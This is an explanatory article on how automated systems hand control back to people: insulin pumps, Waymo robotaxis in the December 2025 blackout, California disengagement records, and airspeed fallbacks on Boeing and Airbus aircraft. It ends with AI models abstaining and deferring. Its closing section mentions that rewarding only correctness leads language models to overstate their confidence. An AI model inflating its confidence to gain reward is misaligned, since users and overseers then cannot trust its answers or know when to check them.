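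The pump does not leave automatic mode all at once. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, a trial of a later Medtronic system, lists "Timeout from Safe Basal—No Calibration" and "Timeout from Safe Basal—Sensor Expired" among the commonest reasons for an exit. The labels point to this sequence:

1. The pump needs a finger-prick reading or a new sensor.
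2. If the user doesn't provide it, the pump stops following the sensor and delivers a cautious background rate.
3. When a time limit runs out, the pump leaves automatic mode and the user has to manage the dose.

This is much gentler than an autopilot disconnecting, because insulin keeps flowing at a preset rate and the user usually has longer to react than a pilot does. But the user may be asleep, and about a quarter of the exits in the trial happened overnight.

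In both of these cases, the pump disengaged because the last evidence that the sensor was right had become too old, not because it had detected a wrong reading. A user whose sensor was working perfectly could therefore lose automatic control by missing a finger prick, which is a false alarm from the user's side.

### Why people gave up the 670G

Many users decided the automatic mode was not worth the trouble. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of research on these devices, reports that 33% of adults had stopped using the 670G system after 12 months, and 30% of children after six months. The main reasons included sensor error alerts, too many alarms, and the work of calibrating the sensor and pricking fingers.

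They gave up a real benefit. In the trial that led to the 670G's approval, adults spent 1.2 more hours a day in the target glucose range than before, and adolescents 1.7 more. The trial had no randomised control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention participants received.

A study of 71 Australian children on hybrid closed-loop systems (the type to which the 670G belongs) followed the decline month by month. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* reports these averages:

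| Time since starting | Sensor in use | Automatic mode on |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 85% | 78% |
| 3 months | 83% | 69% |
| 6 months | 79% | 63% |

The children wore the sensor almost as much as before, but the gap between sensor wear and automatic mode use grew from 7 to 16 percentage points. Most of the drop in automatic mode use therefore came from time when they were wearing a working sensor with automatic mode off. Only six of the 71 children had stopped using automatic mode by six months. The rest of the decline must have come from children who used it less without quitting, and a count of those who quit would miss them.

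Alarms can lead people to stop using even a device that only measures. *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring* followed children with glucose sensors, 25 of whom stopped using them within two years. Seven of the 25 cited too many alarms, the most common specific reason. The other 18 stopped for other reasons, such as technical problems or seeing no benefit.

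*The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* adds causes unrelated to self-diagnosis, including insurance coverage, supply problems and discomfort from wearing the device. In one diverse group of adults, 31% never switched the automatic mode on, so false alarms in that mode cannot explain their decision. Users blamed the alerts, but none of these studies varied the number of alerts while keeping everything else the same, so they cannot show how many users would have stayed if the pump had interrupted them half as often.

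The people who most need the help may be the first to lose it. The same review reports that users who started with poorer glucose control tended to use the algorithm less, although they had more to gain from it, perhaps because keeping it running felt like more work. A designer who looks only at the average across all users would miss this.

### What changed in the later pumps

Medtronic replaced the 670G in 2021 with the 770G, which had newer hardware but the same algorithm. The 780G was a bigger change. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, published in 2022, analysed data from 4,120 users and found that they spent 94.1% of the time in automatic mode. Automatic mode ended an average of 0.9 times a week per user, with the system ending it 0.4 times and the user 0.5 times.

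In the earlier trial of Medtronic's advanced system, participants spent more than 94% of the time in automatic mode and had 1.2 exits from it a week. Missed calibrations caused 0.3 of those exits and expired sensors caused 0.2. A sensor that needed no finger-prick calibration would have removed about a quarter of the exits. This is a better remedy than a looser threshold because it reduces needless exits without missing more faults.

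The 94% for the 780G and the 63% for the Australian children can't be compared fairly, because the studies covered different people over different periods, and data from pumps in use tend to leave out people who have stopped using theirs. But the gap is large. If both figures held for the same users, the less-used system would have to provide about one and a half times as much benefit per hour of use to match the other's total.

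The number of exits also doesn't measure how long people stay out of automatic mode. Users who are in it 94.1% of the time spend about 10 hours a week outside it. At 0.9 exits a week, that is roughly 11 hours per exit, though a few users with very long gaps could account for much of it. An exit does little harm if the user reverses it within minutes, so a pump that is easy to restart may help as much as one that disengages less often.

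### One helper, many cars

Unlike a pump, which has its own user, a robotaxi (a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat) shares its human helpers with the rest of the fleet. When its software is uncertain, the car can stop and send a question to a remote assistant, who answers while the car keeps control of the driving. California's rules distinguish this assistant from a remote driver, who can steer or brake from a distance. The car initiates the request, but it gets an answer only when an assistant is free.

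Let *n* be the number of cars on the road, *k* the number of requests each moving car makes per hour, and *m* the minutes a person needs per request. The fleet then creates *n k m* minutes of work per hour. With *s* people on duty, 60 *s* staff minutes are available, so the staff can keep up only if

*n k m* < 60 *s*

The example below uses 800 cars. That is roughly the size of the Bay Area fleet of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The other numbers are invented. Ten people are on duty, and each request takes one minute.

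| | Ordinary evening | Citywide fault |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per moving car per hour | 0.5 | 4 |
| Staff minutes needed per hour if all cars keep moving | 400 | 3,200 |
| Staff minutes available per hour | 600 | 600 |
| Cars standing still at any moment | about 7 | about 650 |

On an ordinary evening, the staff are busy two thirds of the time and the cars hardly wait. Each request takes a minute to answer, so during the fault the ten people can still handle only 600 an hour. That is enough to keep 150 cars moving if each makes four requests an hour. The other 650 stand in the road, and each car waits more than an hour for an answer.

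The change from normal service to gridlock is abrupt. With these numbers, the staff can keep up if each car makes no more than 0.75 requests an hour. Above that rate, the queue grows until enough cars have stopped to bring the number of requests down. If each car made four requests an hour, the company would need at least 54 people on duty to keep all 800 moving, compared with seven on an ordinary evening.

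Sharing helpers saves money because cars normally get into difficulty at different times. The same assumption of independence fails when ice blocks several speed sensors at once. If one event causes trouble for every car at once, a request that would have delayed a passenger by 30 seconds on another day can block a junction for an hour. The harm of a needless request therefore depends on how many other cars are requesting help. The same problem arises when AI agents stop to ask the same person for approval.

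### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said the outage produced "a concentrated spike" in these requests, and the slow answers added to the congestion.

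This matches the arithmetic, but outsiders can't check it against actual figures. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic. The 7,000 crossings are also weak evidence of whether the requests were necessary, since a person may have confirmed some of those crossings.

*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of that hearing, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is hard to reconcile with Jacobs's figure of just over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, unless the fleet was larger than he reported or the 1,500 counts stops rather than cars. The summary also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one of them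 delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Text messages between the mayor, Daniel Lurie, and Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, give a rough timeline. According to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), Waymo was telling reporters at 4 p.m. that its cars were still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie wrote that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana replied that every location he had reported was clear and that her teams had finished before 7 p.m.

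Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for police, firefighters and ambulance crews. In one case the city waited almost an hour for a response. Waymo has since introduced a triage system to put urgent calls ahead of routine requests from cars.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. A remote assistant helping the car at the back of a line can't get it moving until someone has moved the car at the front. A staffing formula that treats requests as separate jobs is therefore too optimistic.

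Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. This is fair insofar as engineers generally program such cars to stop and request help when uncertain. But the staffing and the software are hard to separate, because the software determines how many requests the staff receive. Waymo said its confirmation checks dated from early deployment, when a fleet would have produced far fewer requests.

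The company's remedies acted on different parts of the formula. During the blackout it told the cars to pull over and park, which lowers *n*. According to Smart Cities Dive, it then announced a fleetwide update so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively", which lowers *k*. Loosening the threshold for requesting help is useful if most of the requests were needless, but a car that asks less often will also sometimes go ahead when a person would have told it to wait.

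Making cars more decisive would not solve every citywide event. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 18 November 2026 that several cars had caused traffic jams in a storm because they could not get through flooded streets. Driving into deep water would have been worse than stopping. In such cases a company can avoid the jam only by keeping cars away from the area or having enough people ready to move them.

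Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. California's new rules set training and qualification requirements for remote assistants. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had also proposed a permit for each assistant, but dropped the idea after the industry objected that assistants do not drive. A permit would have given some evidence of each assistant's competence, but whether assistants can keep up with frequent requests for help depends on how many are on duty.

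### Who ended automatic control in California's tests

California has the longest public record of who ends automatic control in cars. From 2014, companies testing automated vehicles on its roads had to report their disengagements every year. The former rule in the California Code of Regulations also required them to state who or what initiated each one, such as the test driver or the automated system.

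Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, counted the reports for two years at the US Department of Transportation:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiated by the system | 937 (11%) | 1,087 (17%) |
| Initiated by the driver | 7,279 (89%) | 5,495 (84%) |
| Total | 8,216 | 6,562 |

The counts for 2023 add up to 20 more than the total, which makes little difference to the shares. Companies had told their drivers to take over whenever they were in any doubt, and some takeovers were only a courtesy to other road users, so the shares don't show that the cars failed to detect more than four fifths of their own problems. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites earlier work in which drivers initiated 80% of disengagements because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or they did not trust the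 car enough. Many of these disengagements were in effect false alarms by the driver, though the share is unknown.

The table also describes Apple's test cars and drivers more than automated driving in general, because Apple submitted about 73% of all reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Companies also defined a reportable takeover differently. Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeover and left out cases where nothing bad would have followed. A company that reported every takeover would look worse than Waymo even if its cars drove equally well.

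People have still used the counts to judge safety. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Nuro, which is working with Uber on a robotaxi service, fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro's cars may have got worse, but the figure could also have fallen because the company moved to harder streets, tried out new software or hired more cautious drivers. Judging companies this way also encourages the wrong behaviour, because a company can improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before they step in.

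*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such records are useful for monitoring a company but cannot rank companies unless the driving conditions and definitions match. Severe crashes are also so rare that demonstrating a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Test vehicles in California drove a total of just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). That release describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out cars running under a deployment permit, which by then included the best-known robotaxis.

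California's 2026 rules no longer require companies to report every disengagement. The DMV removed the requirement because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies now have to report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. They must also report their mileage, crashes and certain hard-braking events.

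The industry had asked for this change, but it will remove precautionary takeovers from the public record, including those in which a driver correctly sensed trouble that the car had not detected. If the car logged no malfunction, the company has to decide whether a reportable failure occurred, so silent failures are the easiest kind to leave out.

On the other hand, companies will have to report when a driverless car becomes immobilised, in service as well as in testing. The old reports would not have included robotaxis operating under a deployment permit, even if they got stuck at junctions where the traffic lights had lost power. The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it, which could reduce the number of cars that get stuck in the next power cut.

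## Could the machine keep control instead of letting go?

An insulin pump that lacks a fresh calibration first falls back on a cautious preset rate and only later leaves the dosing to its user. Other systems could have a similar step between full automatic control and none. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it can still complete its task or reach a safe state after a fault. An autopilot that loses its speed readings could fly on a speed calculated from other measurements, or hold the aircraft steady without using speed. It could also transfer control gradually, or wait for the pilot to confirm before letting go. All of these options give the person more time, but the machine may be doing the wrong thing in the meantime.

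### Calculating airspeed without pitot probes

The lift equation used earlier to predict the angle of attack can also be solved for speed. The pressure due to the aircraft's motion is *q* = ½ *ρ V*², where *ρ* is the density of the air and *V* the speed. Putting this into the lift equation gives

*V* = √( 2 *n m g* / [*ρ S* (*C*₀ + *C*₁ *α*)] )

Accelerometers supply the load factor *n*, fuel records supply the mass *m*, and angle-of-attack sensors supply *α*, so the calculation does not need a pitot probe. But lift also depends on the flaps and on the Mach number, which is not known until the speed is known. A patent assigned to Textron Innovations describes a method that starts from an assumed Mach number, calculates a speed, and repeats the calculation until the result settles.

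Small errors in the angle of attack cause significant errors in the calculated speed. Air France 447 was cruising at about 275 knots with an angle of attack of about 2.5 degrees. Suppose, using values invented for illustration, that *C*₀ + *C*₁ *α* is 0.25 + 0.1 *α*, which gives 0.5 at that angle. If the sensor reads half a degree too high, the sum becomes 0.55 and the calculated speed falls to 262 knots, 13 knots too low.

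A frozen sensor is more dangerous. If it sticks at 2.5 degrees and the aircraft then slows in level flight, nothing on the right-hand side of the formula changes, so the calculated speed stays at 275 knots all the way to the stall.

Angle-of-attack sensors can freeze, as they did at Bilbao and Perpignan. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* required new emergency instructions for the A320 family because an older backup speed display could be wrong when ice affected two of these sensors at once.

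Other evidence can make the calculation less dependent on them. The Boeing patent *Flight control system for determining estimated dynamic pressure* (Li, Rupnik and colleagues, 2020) uses drag as well as lift. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) describes the engine as another source of airspeed, less sensitive to debris than a pitot tube. But ice probably blocked pressure sensors in the engines of Air Algérie 5017, so weather may also corrupt an engine-based speed.

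### The Boeing 787 had a second speed and still disconnected

The Boeing 787 calculates a speed from the angle of attack and inertial data. The Points Guy, a travel website, explains that the aircraft can show the pilots this speed if all three pitot readings are faulty. But the ATSB's *Erratic airspeed indications, Boeing 787-8, VH-VKE* (2017) describes a design in which a large difference between the calculated speed and the pitot speed disconnected the autopilot.

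On 21 December 2015, a Jetstar 787 with 302 people on board was halfway through an eight-hour flight from Melbourne to Singapore when ice crystals affected all three probes, making the measured speed erratic for about 17 seconds. Within five seconds of the two speeds diverging, the autopilot had disconnected and the flight controls had switched to a secondary mode with fewer protections. Two very brief losses of valid speed data, each longer than a tenth of a second, were enough to trigger the mode change.

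The readings soon recovered, but the crew could not restore the normal mode in flight, and the autopilot does not work in the secondary mode. They set pitch and thrust from a table, which also helped them identify the most accurate speed indication. They then flew by hand to Darwin and landed safely.

Disconnecting the autopilot was defensible, since a difference between two speed readings does not show which is wrong. The design is harder to defend, because it let a 17-second fault disable the autopilot for the rest of the flight. In a similar event in 2014, a 787 crew regained the normal mode after four minutes by cycling a switch for the flight computers. After the Jetstar flight, Boeing changed the software so that the data must be missing for longer before the secondary mode takes over.

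An autopilot that stays engaged does not protect the aircraft if the pilots act on a false display. The FAA (2016) received three reports of 787s on which the displayed speed suddenly dropped far below the true speed. In one case, the pilot overrode the engaged autopilot because of the false reading. Under the resulting rule, crews should avoid abrupt inputs when the displayed speed suddenly drops, and disconnect the autopilot before flying by hand.

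According to an unreliable-airspeed checklist on the FAA's website, the autopilot and autothrottle may keep receiving invalid data after the crew have switched the faulty side to another source. A substitute speed therefore has to reach both the displays and the autopilot, or the pilots and the autopilot will be using different speeds.

### Airbus's autopilot stays engaged

Airbus has gone further. Its older autopilots disconnected unless at least two airspeed sources agreed. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes an upgrade based on a calculated speed, the "digital backup speed", which uses the angle of attack, load factor, weight and configuration of the aircraft. The upgraded autopilot gives up functions in stages:

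| What still works | What the autopilot does |
|---|---|
| One of the three air data sources, with the backup speed to check it | Stays engaged, but cannot land automatically |
| Only the backup speed | Stays engaged, but follows only targets that the pilots select, and cannot land automatically |
| No air data, and no backup speed | Holds level flight and heading, if the flaps and landing gear are retracted |

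In the last case, the autothrust keeps the aircraft in the middle of its safe range, with some room for error on both sides.

The backup speed is accurate to within 15 knots, and the display strikes through the last digit to show that it is approximate. An error of about half a degree in the angle of attack would produce a speed error of nearly 15 knots, by the illustrative formula above. Pilots can switch the backup off when the probes thaw, so a short fault need not affect the rest of the flight as it did on the Jetstar 787.

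With this upgrade, the autopilot on Air France 447 might have stayed engaged, because the angle-of-attack sensors were still working when the pitot probes iced up. But the A330's computers rejected angle-of-attack data whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, so a backup that kept this rule could fail because of the fault it was meant to cover.

An earlier Airbus backup, optional on the A330, would not have helped flight 447, because crews could use it only below 25,000 feet and the flight was at 35,000. In 2006, FlightGlobal described it as a speed scale with red and green bands and the instruction "fly the green". Barthe (2007), writing in Airbus's safety magazine, presented it as a replacement for the tables of pitch and thrust.

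Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) states that its autopilot upgrades have cut autopilot losses after system failures by 70%. The manufacturer's figure also covers failures of the landing gear system and the flight management computer. Most reported losses came from the flight management computer, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the upgrades help when airspeed data is faulty.

According to the same brochure, the backup speed function activates more than once a day across the fleet. That shows the function is needed, but its reliability can't be judged without a count of needless activations. Early in 2026, 31% of A320-family aircraft and 11% of A330s had the digital backup speed.

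Airbus also offers new software that lets the computers keep some control after the autopilot disconnects. In alternate law, the mode that flight 447 entered, the software limits how far the pilot can raise the nose. This is meant to delay a stall if a pilot keeps pulling back, as the flying pilot on flight 447 did. No A330 had the software when the brochure appeared.

Test pilots had expected this general direction. In *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012), Terry Lutz of Airbus predicted that autopilots would remain usable in many degraded conditions, and Boeing's Mike Carriker said that the 787's autopilot could stay engaged even after both engines failed. The 787's autopilot disconnects when its speeds disagree, but an engine failure does not make its data wrong.

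### Holding steady until the data return

A simpler fallback is to fly without the missing measurement or a substitute for it. The procedure for unreliable airspeed does this by setting a fixed pitch and engine power. Pilots normally have to carry it out, but a computer could too if its pitch and engine data were still good.

In the BEA's simulation of Air France 447, the aircraft stayed close to its pitch and altitude without any stick movements, which supports this idea. A mode that held the pitch, kept the wings level and set suitable power would probably have given the crew about 50 seconds to read their instruments.

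Industrial plants face the same choice when a controller loses the measurement it regulates. Depending on how engineers configure it, a controller may do one of the following when an instrument marks its data as bad:

- *Hold the last output.* A valve stays where it was.
- *Go to a preset output.* The valve opens or closes to a position chosen in advance as safe.
- *Go to manual.* The valve usually stays where it was, but an operator has to adjust it and later restore automatic control.

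A water tank has a base of 4 square metres and a faulty level sensor. Water flows in and out at 10 cubic metres per hour, and the level is 1 metre below the rim. If the inlet valve holds its position, the level stays constant as long as the outflow does. If the outflow drops to 8 cubic metres per hour, the level rises by half a metre per hour and the tank overflows after two hours. If the outflow stops, it overflows after 24 minutes.

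Closing the inlet valve would prevent the overflow. But if the tank held 6 cubic metres and the outflow continued at 10 cubic metres per hour, the tank would be empty in 36 minutes, which could damage a pump or stop whatever it supplies. A preset output is therefore safe only if the designers have chosen the right danger to guard against.

Flight 447 also shows the weakness of holding the last output. The autothrust had just been slowing the aircraft down when it disconnected, so the engines stayed at a temporary setting with too little power for level flight. A preset value for the aircraft's weight and altitude would have been better.

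Holding the last command works best when the machine can remain in the state that command leads to. Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, describe a robot arm that keeps following the last reference it received if communication fails. The same controller lets the arm yield when it meets resistance, so holding a position is less likely to damage the robot or the pipe. An operator checks each step before the next begins. This robot has lost its commands rather than received false data, but it still shows how holding depends on the machine, since an arm can wait an hour for an operator while an aircraft has to keep moving and eventually land.

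### Sharing the controls during a takeover

A machine can also reduce its share of control gradually. Huang, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation*, designed a system that does this in a car. It works as follows:

1. The system predicts the car's path half a second ahead.
2. It rates the risk of leaving the safe area or hitting another vehicle on a scale from 0 to 1.
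3. As the risk rises, it lowers a limit *α*ₐ on the automation's authority, which also runs from 0 to 1.
4. If a faulty command is much too large or has the wrong sign, the system replaces it with *α*ₐ times the command the automation should have given.
5. The driver's own input is added to the result.

Suppose the car needs 2 degrees of steering, but a fault produces 19. With *α*ₐ at 0.4, the automation contributes 0.8 degrees and the driver supplies the other 1.2. The fault can no longer steer the car off the road, and the driver has less to do than if the automation had disengaged completely.

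Huang and colleagues tested the design in simulations of a steering fault on a straight road and an acceleration fault on a bend. The car stayed on course in both. But the "driver" was a mathematical model, based on five people who had practised lane changes in a simulator, and it responded with a lag of 0.2 seconds. In the takeover experiments, real drivers who had looked away needed 2.7 seconds on average. At the test speed of 15 metres per second, a car travels about 41 metres in that time.

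Step 4 also requires the system to determine what the correct command would have been. It can do this if a healthy computer is sending commands to a faulty steering motor. But if fog has hidden a car from the cameras, both the risk estimate and the command the system treats as correct may be wrong. The design therefore suits faults in carrying out a command better than faults in the data behind it.

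#### Thirty-two drivers in a simulator

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, compared a full takeover with one in which driver and automation each had a fixed 50% share of control. The 32 participants, 25 years old on average, followed another car along a misty city street. In the less urgent scenario, the automation failed for a reason unrelated to traffic, such as a sensor fault, and the car ahead braked hard one second later. In the urgent one, the car ahead braked at the same moment as the takeover request.

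The main measure was the minimum time to collision, the shortest time in which the two cars would have hit each other at their current speeds. Shared control increased it in both scenarios (p = 0.024 and p = 0.044), but did not significantly reduce how long drivers spent dangerously close to a collision. Drivers generally braked later with shared control, perhaps because they relied on the automation to help.

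In the urgent scenario, 26 drivers had over 0.2 seconds more margin with shared control than in a full takeover, five stayed within 0.2 seconds of their full-takeover result, and one lost more than 0.2 seconds. Several drivers still crashed with shared control, but since only one did much worse than in a full takeover, most of them had probably had very little margin there too.

Zhou and colleagues link poor results to higher mental workload and recommend training. The evidence is thin, because the group that did worse with shared control had only one driver.

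A larger problem is that the automation's half of the control followed inputs recorded from an experienced driver, so it still drove competently after the supposed sensor failure. The experiment therefore shows that competent automation can make a takeover safer, but it does not test automation that acts on bad data.

A fixed half share could then be harmful. Suppose a driver at 50 km/h brakes as hard as possible, which would normally slow the car at 8 metres per second squared, while the automation detects no obstacle and does not brake. If the system averages the two commands, the car slows at 4 metres per second squared, and the stopping distance doubles from 12 to 24 metres. The driver needs to be able to cancel the machine's share at once. Curran and colleagues avoid averaging in their proposal for the 737 MAX by choosing either the pilot or the automation, but the system that chooses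 also has to rely on sensors.

### Making the pilot confirm

When one pilot hands the controls to another, the second pilot confirms it aloud, but an autopilot can disconnect without any such exchange. AVweb's *Autopilot Automation* reports that the human-factors researcher Eric Geiselman compares this to a pilot who suddenly throws up his hands and says "Your plane!" In 2013, he and his co-authors proposed that the autopilot give more warning and keep control until the pilot acknowledges having it.

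If the machine kept control, the aircraft would not be left with nobody flying it without anyone realizing. The pilot would also have a moment to take hold of the controls. Bill Stone of Garmin told AVweb that pilots should grip them tightly at a handover because the aircraft may be out of trim and need considerable force.

The proposal only works if the autopilot has a substitute speed or a holding mode to use while it waits, and a rule for what to do if nobody answers. In that case, a car can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, but an aircraft in cruise can at best continue on a steady course.

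A pilot can also acknowledge control without understanding the situation. On Air France 447, the flying pilot said "I have the controls" almost as soon as the alarm sounded. He would have passed the test Geiselman proposed, but he then pulled the aircraft into a climb. Asking him to confirm that the airspeed was unreliable, or to set a particular pitch, might have been more useful, but it would have taken longer.

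### When should the machine stay engaged?

The choice depends partly on how likely the substitute is to be wrong too. Return to the invented scale on which an announced handover does 10 units of harm and a silent failure 100. Suppose that staying engaged on a good substitute does 1 unit of harm, and let *p* be the chance that the substitute is wrong when the original data have failed. Staying engaged is then better if

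1 × (1 − *p*) + 100 *p* < 10

which means that *p* must be below about 9%. Here *p* is not the sensor's ordinary failure rate. An angle-of-attack sensor may fail very rarely, but if one in five ice clouds that block the pitot probes also freezes it, *p* is 20% in those clouds and the autopilot should let go.

The limit rises if the machine announces the fault immediately but keeps control. The crew can then watch the aircraft closely, so a wrong substitute should do less harm. If the harm falls from 100 to 40, staying engaged is better as long as *p* is below about 23%. Announcing a fault and releasing the controls are separate decisions, and many of the worst outcomes of staying engaged happen when the machine doesn't announce the fault.

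On Air Algérie 5017, the autopilot stayed engaged while the aircraft slowed by only about a quarter of a knot per second. If a warning had sounded when the slowdown began, the aircraft would have lost less than 3 knots in another ten seconds before the handover. It used up its speed margin because the slowdown continued for so long without a warning.

Other faults leave no time to wait. On Qantas 72, false angle-of-attack data made the elevators move at once, and people hit the ceiling within seconds. A function that can do this much damage should stop acting as soon as its data become doubtful, especially if the aircraft can fly without it. The redesigned MCAS stops acting when its two sensors disagree.

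The machine also needs a state in which it can safely wait. Level flight at a known power setting is safe for a while high in the cruise, but not close to the ground, and Airbus's mode for flying without air data is not available with the flaps or landing gear extended. Recovering an aircraft that is already out of control is a harder problem, and staying in level flight does not solve it. Lutz told the 2012 forum that testing a fully automatic recovery in all the unusual situations where it might be needed would be "very, very difficult".

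Delaying the disconnection helps a pilot who was talking to air traffic control a moment ago much more than one who is already holding the controls and knows what has failed. That second pilot gains little and may be hindered by a machine that is still acting. But if the automation disconnects less often, pilots will have less experience of disconnections, and those that remain will tend to happen when the substitute data have failed as well. At the same forum, Carriker wanted pilots to practise flying by hand what the automation normally flies, so that they would recognise the situation when it "drops".

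## Can AI models tell when to hand a task back?

An autopilot can compare its airspeed with another sensor, or with a speed calculated from lift. An AI model that labels an image or answers a question usually has no similar way to check its answer. Physics limits how fast an airliner can slow down, but nobody can write down similar limits on how a pedestrian may look in a photograph.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by researchers and by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, describes two ways that machine learning differs from conventional software. A learned component's behavior comes mostly from data rather than written instructions, so an inspector can't find the rule for a given case by reading the code. Learning is also a statistical process. The training examples are only a sample, the chosen type of model may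 not fit the task, and the training procedure may not find the best solution. A model can have all of these errors even when every sensor and processor works, so tests for broken parts won't find them.

### Valid data unlike anything in training

Suppose a camera sends a sharp, correct image of an overturned lorry to a model whose training images included no overturned lorries. The image is valid, but researchers call it out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from.

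The model's confidence does not necessarily drop in such a case. Take a very simple classifier that sorts objects into two types by a single measurement *x* and calculates its confidence in the first type as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The model's training examples all had values of *x* between −2 and 2. Its confidence is 88% at *x* = 2 and rises to 99.995% at *x* = 10, far outside the training range, because the formula continues the trend.

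One remedy is to measure how far a new input lies from the nearest training example and hand the task back if the distance is too great. This is easy when the input is a single measurement, but an image contains millions of numbers, and Delseny and colleagues note that a suitable distance can be hard to define for such data. Two photographs of the same empty street can differ in almost every pixel because the sun has moved, while a child stepping into the road changes only a few. Another remedy is to train several models and check whether they disagree. But if they all learned from the same examples, they may have the same gaps and fail together, as sensors can when water freezes in all of them. Both checks also need a threshold, which involves the same trade-off between missed faults and false alarms as it does for sensors.

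### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a model attaches a confidence *p* to each answer and abstains if *p* is below a threshold. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers. A higher threshold lowers the coverage and, if more confident answers are more often correct, also lowers the error rate on the questions it answers.

The best threshold depends on the cost of abstaining. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer nothing, and an abstention *d*. If the confidence is accurate, answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so the model should abstain when 1 − *p* > *d*, or

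*p* < 1 − *d*

Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who published a paper on pattern recognition in 1970, sets how confident a model should be before it answers rather than abstains. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 questions. It is 99% confident on 500 of them, 95% on 200, 80% on another 200 and 50% on the last 100, and it answers correctly at those rates.

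| Minimum confidence to answer | Coverage | Error on the answered share | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.5% | 105 |
| 70% | 90% | 6.1% | 65 |
| 90% | 70% | 2.1% | 45 |
| 97% | 50% | 1.0% | 55 |

The 97% threshold has the lowest error rate but costs more than the 90% threshold, because the model hands back another 200 questions on which it would have made only ten mistakes.

The rule depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, which can't be judged from the model's output alone. If the model is right on only 80% of the questions where its stated confidence is 95%, the cost at the 90% threshold rises from 45 to 75, and the 97% threshold becomes the better choice.

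### The person may be wrong too

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same cost, but someone still has to deal with the question, and that person may also get it wrong. Methods for "learning to defer" take this into account. If the person would err with probability *h* and their time costs *k*, the model should hand over only when

1 − *p* > *h* + *k*

Suppose a model is 85% confident in its reading of a medical scan, so its expected error is 0.15, and using a doctor's time carries a penalty of 0.02. If the doctor errs on 5% of such scans, handing over has an expected loss of 0.07, so the model should hand over. If the doctor errs on 20%, the expected loss is 0.22 and the model should keep the scan, although its confidence is the same.

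Developers can estimate *h* from records of a person's past decisions, but those records usually come from people who were doing the whole job. Someone who has only been supervising may do worse, as Bainbridge warned. If the model keeps the easy cases, the person's old average will also overstate how well they do on the harder ones left to them. *k* can rise sharply when many machines ask for help at once, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

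### Confidence and the reward for guessing

Both rules need a model whose confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration alone is not enough. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to choose which questions to hand back.

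Language models learn to solve hard problems partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some outputs and not others. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), almost all successful applications to reasoning reward only correctness, which often worsens calibration and leads to more wrong answers in other fields. The method it proposes has the model state a confidence *q* with each answer, and subtracts a penalty known as the Brier score. The reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

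*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

This is highest when *q* = *p*. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, it scores 0.36 on average by reporting 60% and only 0.20 by reporting 100%, so it no longer gains by overstating its confidence.

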